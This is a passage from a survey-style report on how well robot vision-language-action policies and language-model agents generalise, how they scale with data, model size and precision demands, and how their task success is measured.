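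These drops probably overstate the effect of the changes. π0.5 fell from 97% to 74.5% when the researchers compressed its images as JPEGs at quality 90, which most people wouldn't notice. It also scored between 74% and 76% with very slight changes to the brightness, the shadows or the joint readings. Yet it scored 93% with five extra objects on the table. The other policies show a similar sudden loss under the mildest settings. Something in the set-up of the altered runs may have lowered scores regardless of the change. If so, the right baseline for π0.5 is about 75%, and the 22 changes lowered its score by around 12 points on average instead of 34.

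### New objects

As *APT* (2026) points out, none of the variants in LIBERO-Plus changes the robot's task, so a perfect score there would not show whether the robot can do new tasks. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with five levels, each adding a difficulty to the last. Level 1 shifts the objects slightly and Level 2 shifts them more. Level 3 rearranges them, for example by swapping the target with something else. Level 4 changes colours, textures and sizes, and adds lookalikes and objects the robot has never handled. Level 5 also rewords the instruction.

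The researchers collected new demonstrations for this benchmark, with six tasks per scene on average, so that a policy couldn't infer the task from the scene. They then fine-tuned five VLAs on these demonstrations.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 65% | 53% | 36% | 24% | 18% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 43% | 33% | 19% | 13% | 10% |
| X-VLA | 30% | 23% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
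| π0 | 29% | 22% | 11% | 8% | 5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29% | 18% | 9% | 6% | 4% |

Within Level 4, π0.5 succeeded on 29% of tasks with lookalike objects but only 7% of tasks with unseen ones. No other policy exceeded 2.1% on unseen objects.

That 7% reflects changes in position as well as the new object, because Level 4 keeps all the position changes from the earlier levels. The policies also trained on only about four demonstrations per task (2,520 for 600 tasks) and had no more than 1.1 times the average time a person needed. Extending the time limit raised their scores, up to a limit of about 1.3 times the human average.

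A robot can do much better when only the object changes and the robot has already learned the procedure. To distinguish causes of failure, *VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) grades 170 tasks separately by task structure, command wording and scene appearance. Its task groups cover safety, distracting objects, extrapolation beyond the training examples, and long tasks. Each group has three levels of difficulty, and policies train only on the easiest.

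*StellaVLA* (2026) tests a VLA that receives one demonstration of the new task at test time, without further training. On tasks with unseen objects, it succeeded 80% of the time at all three levels. Unlike the policies in LIBERO-X, it had already seen a demonstration of what to do, so it only needed to do the same thing with a different object.

### New combinations of familiar parts

A robot may have learned to pick up a bowl and to put a pan on the stove without ever putting the bowl on the stove. If it can't do this new task, it has failed to reuse what it learned. Failure with a kind of object or scene that wasn't in its training is different, because the robot may lack the necessary examples.

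*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark that separately tests situations like those in training, new combinations, and new domains. π0.5, the best policy overall, succeeded on 64.0% of the new spatial combinations but only 21.2% of the new task combinations. The main causes of failure were unstable perception and actions that did not match the situation.

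The policies that Zhou and colleagues tested on LIBERO-PRO had memorised their scenes and almost never managed new combinations.

### Wholly new tasks

The standard test in RLBench, an older set of simulated tasks, trains a policy on 18 kinds of task and tests it on variations of the same 18 (*Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation*, 2026). The AGNOSTOS benchmark, from *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025), keeps those 18 for training, with 200 demonstrations of each, and tests on 23 others. Thirteen of the new tasks share a type of object or motion with the training tasks, and ten share neither. Every task gets three sets of 25 attempts.

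| System | 13 related tasks | 10 unrelated tasks | All 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PerAct, trained only on the 18 tasks | 19% | 8% | 14% |
| π0 | 22% | 12% | 17.5% |
| X-ICM with a 7-billion-parameter language model | 29% | 17% | 23.5% |
| X-ICM with a 72-billion-parameter language model | 38% | 20% | 30% |

X-ICM, the researchers' own method, uses a general language model with no robot training. It gives the model text descriptions of 18 relevant demonstrations, listing the object coordinates and then the key hand positions. The model continues the pattern by writing hand positions for the new task. X-ICM's lead over π0 is hard to interpret because X-ICM received exact object positions from the simulator, whereas π0 had to infer them from camera images. π0 also dates from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best VLAs could do in late 2026.

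Success rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. π0 succeeded 85% of the time on a task with a fridge and never on one with an umbrella. VoxPoser, which uses a language model to compose a map of where the hand should go, never succeeded on the fridge task but succeeded 83% of the time on a task with a bin, where π0 succeeded 1% of the time. PerAct's 8% average on the unrelated tasks comes mostly from a task with a USB stick, where it succeeded 59% of the time. It didn't exceed 7% on any of the other nine.

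A robot's success on a new task seems to depend heavily on whether a movement it has already learned works for that task. Sorting tasks by how much they share with the training set captures some of this, but it can't predict that π0 will succeed with the fridge and fail with the umbrella.

### Why unfamiliar tasks fail

One cause is that narrow training data encourage models to learn shortcuts. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA on humanoid tabletop tasks with the instructions hidden. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 familiar tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received instructions. The scene alone usually revealed the task, as it does in much of LIBERO.

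*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes the problem with Bayes' rule. In simplified notation,

P(action | image, instruction) ∝ P(action | image) × P(instruction | image, action)

The first factor is how likely the policy would be to take each action if it saw only the scene, and the second is how well the instruction fits each action. Suppose that 98% of the demonstrations in one scene pick up the soup and 2% pick up the butter, and that the instruction "pick up the butter" fits the butter movement ten times as well as the soup movement. The weights are then 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 for the butter and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 for the soup. The instruction raises the chance that the arm goes for the butter from 2% to about 17%, but the arm still goes for the soup 83% of the time because the demonstrations favor it so heavily.

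Shortcuts also make policies sensitive to changes in appearance. Some newer policies predict how the scene will look moments later and use the prediction to choose a movement. *ST-WAM* (2026) reports that these predictions drifted back towards the training scenes when the researchers changed how the real scene looked.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a training method meant to discourage shortcuts. Using only the main camera, the resulting policy had a success rate 12.5 points lower under the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, compared with drops of 37.6 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 52.3 for UniVLA. Its drop was smaller partly because it started lower, succeeding on about 82% of the unaltered tasks compared with about 95% for OpenVLA-OFT. But it still scored higher than OpenVLA-OFT after the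 changes, 69% against 58%.

Fine-tuning can also erode abilities that the original vision-language model had, as Fang and colleagues suspected after the INT-ACT tests. *MAPS* (2025) tests a remedy that limits how much fine-tuning can change the different parts of the network. The researchers trained policies on 90 LIBERO tasks and tested them on the four standard groups, which were new to the policies. MiniVLA, a small VLA, had shown no ability on these groups. With the remedy, it gained 8 points on the tasks with new goals and 10 on the long tasks. Three other designs gained 5 or 6 points on some of the groups. Erosion therefore seems to be a real problem, but most of the difficulty remained after the remedy was applied.

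The robot may also need a movement that nobody has demonstrated. *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio* (2026) explains that in a new combination, the object and its destination can both be familiar while the path between them is not. The policy must then join parts of two separate recordings. This may be why changed starting poses are so difficult, since a new pose, unlike a new background, changes the required movement from the first command onward.

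Fei and colleagues' attempted fix supports this explanation. They created extra training data by replaying recorded movements in altered scenes, which provides examples of new camera angles but not of new starting poses. Success rose from 56% to 93% for camera changes but only from 22% to 30% for starting poses.

### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

Average scores usually decline gradually. In LIBERO-X, π0.5 kept between two-thirds and four-fifths of its success rate at each new level. On the three levels of VLA-Arena, StellaVLA scored 84%, 62% and 43%, and π0.5 scored 69%, 38% and 26%.

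The individual changes in LIBERO-MOR look very different:

| Policy and change | None | Mild | Medium | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, delayed commands | 97% | 73% | 64% | 35% |
| π0.5, camera out of focus | 97% | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| π0.5, brightness | 97% | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| TBD-VLA, missing joint readings | 96% | 68% | 40% | 1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 93% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
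| π0.5, average of all 22 changes | 97% | 71% | 64% | 54% |

The last row falls gradually because it averages changes that made no further difference with changes that stopped the robot completely. Averaging across tasks can have the same effect. If ten tasks each fail abruptly at a different level of difficulty, their average success rate falls gradually as difficulty increases.

VLA-Arena's sets of tasks are just as varied. StellaVLA's score on unfamiliar workflows rose from 64% to 84% as the levels got harder, perhaps because the demonstration became more useful. Every method compared, including StellaVLA, scored close to zero on the long tasks above the easiest level.

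LIBERO-Plus also has five difficulty levels, but they can't show how success falls as tasks get harder, because Fei and colleagues assigned each variant to a level by counting how many of four policies solved it. Those four policies must therefore score 100% at the first level and 0% at the last, however their success actually declines. In LIBERO-X, Wang and colleagues raise the related objection that levels based on a few models' scores can be biased and are hard to interpret.

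Several changes at once can lower a policy's success rate more than their separate effects suggest. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time on unaltered tasks, 59.7% with a changed camera view and 76.7% with degraded images. If the two changes acted independently, it would succeed 47% of the time with both (59.7% × 76.7% / 97.1%). Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each pair of changes they tested, and the policy consistently did worse than this calculation predicts. A real kitchen may combine an unusual camera view, bad light and a strange layout, so testing one change at a time is likely to make a policy look more robust than it is.

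### Whether easier levels predict harder ones

Policies keep roughly the same ranking when the tasks change. In tests of seven policies by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 was the best and UniVLA the worst, both with and without changes. They stress that their changes reorder the policies, but only CogACT moved up, overtaking GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA. It had trailed them by a negligible two successes in 200 on the unaltered tasks. In LIBERO-X, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 led at every level.

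The size of the drop is much harder to predict. In LIBERO-MOR, GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored exactly 95% on the unaltered tasks, but 57% and 50% on the altered ones. In LIBERO-Plus, π0-FAST, a variant of π0, did worse than π0 on the original tasks (86% against 94%) but better on the altered ones (62% against 54%). In LIBERO-X, policies' success rates at Level 5 were 14% to 28% of their rates at Level 1.

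Robustness to one kind of change is a poor predictor of robustness to another. When the camera moved, π0-FAST was among the best policies, with a 65% success rate, and UniVLA was among the worst, with 2%. With a new starting pose, UniVLA's success rate was 46% and π0-FAST's was 22%.

There is similar evidence from physical robots. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports tests of nine policies on a low-cost tabletop arm. π0.5 had the best average on familiar tasks, and MolmoAct2 had the best on unfamiliar ones. The benchmark used only three rounds of tests, so a small lead could be due to chance.

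### Whether simulated changes match real ones

Simulated tests could exaggerate the problem. Most of the LIBERO policies were fine-tuned on a few dozen tidy demonstrations per task with the camera in one place, so it isn't surprising that they do worse when the camera moves. Someone installing a robot in a factory can bolt the camera down and collect demonstrations under the local lights. Some of the simulated changes are also extreme, and the unexplained loss in LIBERO-MOR shows that a test's set-up can add failures.

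These benchmarks could also understate the drop in success. Most change one feature at a time, and a simulator leaves out much of what goes wrong with real objects, such as a wet sponge sticking to the gripper. SayCan became noticeably less successful when it moved from the replica kitchen to the real one, which is a tiny change by the standards of these benchmarks.

Resolving this would require testing the same policies on the same tasks and changes, both in a simulator and on a physical robot. Chen and colleagues leave real-robot tests to future work. Until that comparison is done, the simulated scores are better evidence of which changes a policy handles worst than of how often it would fail in a particular home. For instance, very different policies share the weakness with starting poses, but there is little reason to expect ABot-M0 to fail 39% of the time when a real arm starts in a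 new pose.

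## What more data and larger models have improved

Many of the policies that failed when someone moved the camera had learned each task from only a few dozen demonstrations. The obvious remedies are more data and a bigger network. SayCan tried a better language model early on when it replaced FLAN with PaLM, but this didn't change how the robot moved. Several groups have since trained the same robot policy on different amounts of data to measure how much additional hours of data help. General-purpose language models can now interpret images and write code well enough to control robots without demonstrations of the task.

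### What a scaling law measures

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to experimental results. It relates performance to the amount of training data, the size of the network or the computing power spent on training. Two forms are common in robotics. In a log-linear law, multiplying the data by ten always adds the same number of percentage points:

success rate = A + B × log₁₀(N)

where N is the amount of data and B is the gain from ten times as much. In a power law, multiplying the data by ten always removes the same share of the remaining failures:

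failure rate = k × N^(−a)

If a is 0.3, each tenfold increase in data halves the failure rate, so success rises from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5%. A log-linear law must eventually stop holding because success rates cannot exceed 100%.

Robot studies apply these formulas to three quantities. The easiest to measure is prediction error. Researchers give the policy camera images from recordings kept out of training and compute how far its proposed movements are from those the person made. The other two quantities are success on tasks the policy has practised and success under conditions it has never met, which matters most for a robot in someone's home.

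Prediction error is the least reliable of these measures. A movement that is two millimetres off adds almost nothing to the average error, but it can make a plug miss its socket. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) considered and rejected prediction error for their study of fine control, *The Curse of Precision*, because it did not reliably track success.

### Practised tasks in unfamiliar conditions

Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, measured prediction error and success under unfamiliar conditions. Their policy, E2EWAM, is a world-action model, which learns to predict the next few camera images as well as the next movements. They trained one copy each on 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,000 hours of robot recordings, then fine-tuned every copy on five real tasks: sorting waste, folding clothes, moving a USB plug from one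 port to another, making iced tea, and dropping a ring onto a post on a rotating platform. For the tests, they changed the objects or the background, or turned the platform faster than in any demonstration.

Average success under these conditions rose from 8% with 200 hours of data to 37% with 3,000, a gain of about 7.5 percentage points with each doubling. Prediction error also fell steadily. All five copies trained for the same number of steps, so the gain came from more varied data rather than more computing. The copy with 200 hours went through its recordings about 15 times, while the copy with 3,000 hours went through them once.

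Five points are weak evidence for a law. Every copy was also trained on demonstrations of all five tasks, so the line describes how robots handle familiar tasks under new conditions. It may look quite different for new tasks.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports a similar experiment with a VLA. Robot demonstrations are slow to collect, so Xiaomi had people do ordinary tasks without a robot, while holding a gripper fitted with sensors. A vision-language model then labelled the recordings. The researchers trained copies of the model on different amounts of this material, up to 20,000 hours, and then gave them all the same training on robot data. They tested the copies on storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The robot data included these tasks, but not the rooms or objects used in the tests.

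| Hours of gripper recordings | Success in new rooms |
| --- | --- |
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

From 2,500 hours upwards, the gain is about 24 points per tenfold increase, almost the same as for E2EWAM. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the robots, tasks and starting points were all different. The last doubling added six points, while the two before it added an average of eight each. This could be the start of diminishing returns or just noise.

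Xiaomi also varied the size of the network. With 2.6 billion parameters the robot succeeded 61% of the time, with 5.1 billion 75%, and with 10.5 billion 79%. Prediction error improved much less with size than with data, so the researchers concluded that data was the main bottleneck. But moving from the smallest network to the middle one raised the success rate about as much as doubling the data twice, a larger gain than one would expect from prediction error alone.

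Scale has helped less with new combinations of familiar steps. RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, includes 16 multi-step tasks excluded from training. Xiaomi's model succeeded on 32% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 15% for the best earlier policy and 1% for π0.5. On tasks included in training, it succeeded on 57% of attempts at multi-step tasks and 80% at single-step ones. The policies differ in design as well as data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to scale.

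A policy with a lot of general training also needs fewer demonstrations of each new task. Xiaomi's researchers prepared 144 hours of demonstrations across four tasks, including loading laundry and refilling a printer with paper, that were absent from their own robot data. After fine-tuning on 36 of those hours, their model succeeded in 75% of attempts and π0.5 in 40%, with ten attempts per task.

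### The price of the last percentage points

Suppose that ten times the data adds ten percentage points. Going from 50% to 90% then takes four tenfold increases, or 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 times the data. A team that started with 1,000 hours would need ten million, which is a year's full-time work for about 5,000 people. The answer depends heavily on the slope:

| Gain from ten times the data | Data needed to go from 50% to 90% |
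| --- | --- |
| 10 points | 10,000 times as much |
| 20 points | 100 times as much |
| 25 points | 40 times as much |

The last row gives E2EWAM's slope. At that rate, going from 37% to 90% would take nearly 400,000 hours, roughly 130 times its current 3,000, if the line stays straight that far.

The last few percentage points of success rate matter most for long tasks, because failures compound from step to step. If the failure rate follows a power law in the amount of data, cutting it from 10% to 1% takes more data than cutting it from 50% to 10%, because it has to fall tenfold instead of fivefold.

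Large data sets don't guarantee a high success rate either. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA called LingBot-VLA on between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of two-armed robot recordings. After fine-tuning, its success rate on 25 practised tasks rose throughout this range, with no sign of levelling off. But on the full set of 100 tasks, tested on four kinds of robot, the version trained on 20,000 hours succeeded only 17% of the time, even with 130 demonstrations of each task. π0.5 succeeded 13% of the time. On one of the robots, LingBot-VLA completed one task in all 15 attempts but never completed dozens of others.

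An hour of data helps a model more when it comes from the robot the model will control. GR00T N1.6, another VLA in the same test, succeeded 14% of the time on the Galaxea R1 Pro but only 3% to 6% of the time on the other three robots. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to the large amount of data from the Galaxea robot in GR00T's original training. A scaling law fitted to one mixture of recordings may therefore not hold for another.

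Better training methods can substitute for a lot of data. Zhao and colleagues trained versions of their policy on the same 245 hours of recordings and tested them on LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark that changes camera angles, lighting and starting poses. A version trained only to copy movements succeeded 2% of the time, while one also trained to predict how the scene would look succeeded 27% of the time. The full E2EWAM, with a larger network and about 6,400 hours of recordings, reached 84%, slightly above ABot-M0's 80%.

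### Why fine control needs so much data

Xu and colleagues studied precision separately from novelty. In a simulator, they trained policies to push a square peg into a hole, stack slender blocks, and roll a ball through a target. Within each task, they varied only how precise the robot had to be. For the peg, the clearance ranged from 10 millimetres down to 4.

At each clearance, failures fell roughly as a power law in the number of demonstrations, but at very different rates. Ten times as many demonstrations eliminated about four-fifths of the failures at 10 millimetres of clearance and about a third at 4 millimetres.

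The researchers also fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a chosen success rate:

log(N) = m / (P − c) + n

where P is the tolerance, c is the tightest tolerance the system could ever achieve, and m and n are constants. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows much faster still. This is what they call the curse of precision.

The researchers estimate the limit c at 2.35 millimetres for the peg. By their formula, tightening the clearance from 10 millimetres to 5 multiplies the demonstrations needed for 50% success by about eight, and tightening it from 5 to 4 multiplies them by another seven. However, their separate power laws for 5 and 4 millimetres imply only a doubling between those clearances, so it's unclear how steep the curve is near the limit. The limit is also an extrapolation, since they never tested the peg at clearances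 below 4 millimetres, and each data point comes from a single training run.

Changes to the system moved the estimated limit a long way:

| Set-up for the peg task | Estimated limit |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 2.35 mm |
| Without the wrist camera | 3.85 mm |
| With more direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| With less variation between scenes | 1.00 mm |

Surprisingly, the policy learned better from the successful runs of a direct demonstration program than from those of the standard, more cautious one. The cautious program realigned the peg twice at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with a 5-millimetre clearance, while the direct program went straight in and succeeded only about half the time. The policy apparently learned less from the cautious program because its pauses made it hard to tell from an image whether to adjust the peg or push it next.

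Network size also mattered. On the ball task, extra data made little consistent difference to a small network, and the power law appeared only with a larger one.

These results all come from simulation, with policies that learned one task from scratch. Physical robots have already done tasks that allow far less than 4 millimetres of slack. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he had expected robots to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras and more demonstrations. Xu and colleagues treat the limit as a property of the whole system, so this is consistent with their view, but their figures in millimetres apply only to the systems they tested.

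### Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, its latest VLA, on 10 November 2026. According to 凤凰网, the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, success rates were 30% to 100% higher than for the previous baseline, and the robot worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so a 100% increase could mean a rise from 45% to 90%, or from 5% to 10%.

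智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives absolute figures for three of the tasks:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

These are big improvements, and two of the three tasks went from impossible to possible. The robot still fails in one of every four attempts to take down a cup and leaves almost half of its sweeps incomplete. Google DeepMind's product page says the model has "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with its results at sweeping. The comparison is between two complete models, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from data, size or training method.

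Most headlines used a 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz, which covers one kind of job. At working car plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into sorted containers in the order the production line needed them. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving.

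It's also unclear whether the 96% refers to individual brackets or whole sets. If it refers to individual brackets, only about two-thirds of ten-bracket sets would be complete and correct. A factory would need someone to check every set, or a second system to catch the errors.

The trial is still better evidence of practical use than most laboratory tests, because the plants weren't built around the robot. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved performance significantly, and that performance dropped only a little on the real line. This fits the finding that a VLA can become reliable at a narrow job fairly quickly if someone collects examples of it.

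### How a coding agent learns a task

A coding agent, by contrast, learns a task without changing its network. It looks at the scene, writes and runs a program, checks a new image, and revises the program if the attempt failed. It also saves code that worked and writes notes about what didn't, and it can read both before the next attempt.

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how people came to try this with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026 with demonstrations of computer work, and its skill at building three-dimensional models suggested it might handle physical space well. The next week, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave it a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The painting was good after five iterations.

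How a language model connects to a robot makes a large difference. In tests that predate Astra, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or had simple tools for orientation. A model that takes seconds to answer can't keep a two-legged robot upright by itself, so a faster program has to handle balance.

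But if that program makes too many of the decisions, the model can't make full use of its abilities. In one of Toropov's tests on a real two-armed robot, Astra could only choose from a list of preset movements with text descriptions, much as PaLM did in SayCan. It succeeded 25% of the time on the easier version of a task. It had succeeded 90% of the time on the harder version when it steered the robot using images. The preset movements were too rigid for the task, and using a far better language model than PaLM did not overcome this.

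### Arms and humanoids

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has built two benchmarks around this approach. In October 2026 it previewed AA-Robotics, in which language models control physical robot arms in the firm's laboratory. The following month it released AA-Robotics-Sim, in which they control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

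In the second benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the agent gets five consecutive practice attempts at each of ten tasks, each attempt in a new scene. It then loses everything except the files it has written. For each task, it makes ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting, layouts and details, starting each with a fresh copy of those files. Nothing it learns in one scored attempt carries over to the next, so the score measures how much useful knowledge it wrote down during practice.

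GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at each of three tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Its true success rate on these tasks may be well below 100%, since a robot that succeeds 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times out of ten. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package in every attempt.

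The models did very badly at household chores. One task was to move a single dish from a table to a dishwasher rack, and all the models together moved five dishes in 90 attempts. Another was to move laundry from a chair to a washing machine, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the drum.

Difficulty grasping the objects is a likelier explanation for these failures than the number of steps or a lack of ordinary precision. Moving one dish is a short task, and Astra seated the part on the cart every time. Piano keys and abacus beads stay in place and need only a push, and a rigid part keeps its shape. A dish lying on a table offers little to hold, and cloth changes shape as soon as the hand touches it. Xiaomi's model completed its own laundry task in 80% of attempts after fine-tuning on the smaller set of demonstrations, so robots can do some laundry tasks.

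Agents are ahead on other tests, however. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports an average success rate of 13.9% for its VLA on the RoboDojo tasks. Astra reached 81.9% on these tasks with ten times the usual number of movements. Without the extra movements, its rate was roughly a third of that, still about twice the VLA's. If the two teams ran the same tasks under the same conditions, a general-purpose model did better than a VLA trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded movement.

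### Recognising a pot and lifting it

RoboColiseum, a simulated testing platform, directly compared general models with specialised policies. According to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), the platform's report came out on 20 October 2026 and covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. All four used the same control software and received the same instructions.

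新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall and Astra 75.99%, effectively a tie. The general models did much better than specialised policies at following instructions and understanding where things are. But on general manipulation, which includes opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, all four general models did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon.

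In one task, the robot had to lift a pot with both arms. The model identified the pot correctly, but the robot gripped it awkwardly and failed. When the testers added a hint to grasp the handles, the robot lifted the pot properly. 新智元 concludes that large models lack physical common sense. The example doesn't quite support this, because the robot's movements were good enough once the model had the hint, and a model of this kind would almost certainly answer correctly if asked how people lift pots. One example is not much evidence either way, but this failure is more like the one with the can of compressed air, where the models had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it when they acted. This kind of fault may be fairly easy to fix, for instance by having the agent write down how it will hold an object before it reaches for it.

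The testers also removed parts of the control software to see what each contributed. Normally, the model receives a report of how far each movement ended from its target. Without these reports, success at following instructions dropped from 90% to 80%. Both rates are multiples of ten, so there were probably few runs, and the drop could be due to one extra failure. Effort changed much more, with the average number of planning decisions rising from 16.7 to 35.6 and the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes.

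Memory helped Astra finish a task. It put a block into a box in all four layouts tested when it had access to its history, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Without a record of what it has just tried, a language model has no information that would lead it to try something else. The same problem made retries nearly useless for the coffee robot.

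### What has become easier, and at what cost

More data and larger models have helped robots most with unfamiliar situations. Policies trained on more data succeed more often with new objects and in new rooms, and general models follow instructions that a VLA fine-tuned on LIBERO would have failed to follow. New combinations of steps remain much harder than practised ones, but the best success rate on new combinations in RoboCasa365 has roughly doubled.

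The evidence on long tasks is less direct, because none of these scaling studies varied only the number of steps. Making each step more reliable must help, since success rates multiply across steps. Agents can also notice a failure and try another method, but this depends on having enough time, as Astra's results on RoboDojo show.

For most of this period, fine control improved least, and the simulated peg example suggests why more demonstrations alone may not be enough. That may be changing. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026 and then large gains within three months, mostly from new models. The gains are uneven, as the dishes and laundry examples show.

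The two approaches also differ in when they require time and money. A VLA is expensive to prepare, but each movement is cheap afterwards. Ten people working 2,000 hours each would need a year to make 20,000 hours of recordings, and the computers are an additional expense. A coding agent needs little preparation but takes time and money whenever it acts. Toropov paid about $5 per attempt to have Astra steer his robot, and had to adjust the set-up because the model was slow to respond. Each attempt by Astra at the household contest tasks cost tens of dollars. RoboColiseum's half-hour average was for simulated tasks that a person would probably finish in a minute or two.

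A rough calculation shows when each makes sense. Xiaomi's smaller fine-tuning set averaged nine hours of demonstrations per task. If the person giving them earns $30 an hour, that costs $270, as much as 54 attempts at $5 each. The true break-even point is higher because this leaves out the robot, the computing and the original training. A factory that sorts thousands of brackets a day would still pass it almost immediately, while a household that wants an unusual task done once would never reach it.

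## How robot performance is measured, and where the measurement fails

People watched SayCan's robot and voted on whether it had succeeded. LIBERO checks success with a program that reads the objects' positions in the simulator, and many researchers now have an AI model watch a recording. All of these methods sometimes give the wrong answer. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, found that 98% report a task success rate and 58% use it as their only main measure, so an error in judging success usually affects a paper's main result.

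A success rate is normally based on outcome judgement, which means checking only whether the final situation matches the instruction. Process judgement means assessing how the robot got there. If a robot drops the milk carton and knocks a chopping board onto the floor, but still puts the milk in the fridge and shuts the door as instructed, its outcome is perfect despite the mistakes along the way. How much the process matters depends on the job, and it matters more for carrying plates around a kitchen than for sorting metal brackets.

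### People watching recordings

A person can use common sense about what an instruction meant, so researchers check most other methods against human judgement. For *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight people rated 800 videos of simulated LIBERO tasks from 1 to 5. The correlation between two people's ratings was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average of all eight ratings had a reliability of about 0.95, and adding a ninth rater would have improved that very little. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), each of ten experts' ratings had a correlation of about 0.91 with those of the rest, but the researchers had told the experts whether each attempt succeeded, which must have helped them agree.

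People agree less often when the difference is subtle. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three people compared 200 pairs of videos from LIBERO and chose the better performance in each. In two-thirds of the pairs, both robots had succeeded or both had failed. All three people agreed on 78.5% of pairs. Three independent, equally accurate judges would agree that often if each picked the better video about 92% of the time.

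Agreement also falls as recordings get longer. For *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators looked for failures in each of 914 AI-generated robot videos. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips over 80 seconds. They agreed even less about how serious a failure was. The lower agreement on long clips matters for judging household tasks, which took several minutes in the first BEHAVIOR contest.

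Raters can agree and still be wrong because they all watch the same video. If the gripper hides an object from the camera, none of the eight raters can see it, and the video doesn't show how hard the gripper squeezed. *SafeStage* (2026), a test of robot safety, treats human labels as a check on consistency rather than as ground truth, because brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see on video.

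Careful laboratories have a second group check the first group's scores. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), people who had not run the robots reviewed the scoring, which led the researchers to correct the scores of five attempts. A second check makes human judgement more reliable but also more expensive.

### Automatic checks of the final state

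A simulator has the exact position of every object, so a short program can check whether the mug is near the coffee dispenser and the gripper has moved away. The check takes almost no effort to run, but it covers only the conditions that someone wrote into it.

*PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from RoboCasa365, the simulated kitchen benchmark, in which the built-in check passed a result that people rejected. The check passed a mug that was under the dispenser but lying on its side. It passed a robot that was told to lower the heat but turned it up, because the knob was within the low range. It also passed a blender lid that touched the blender without covering the opening.

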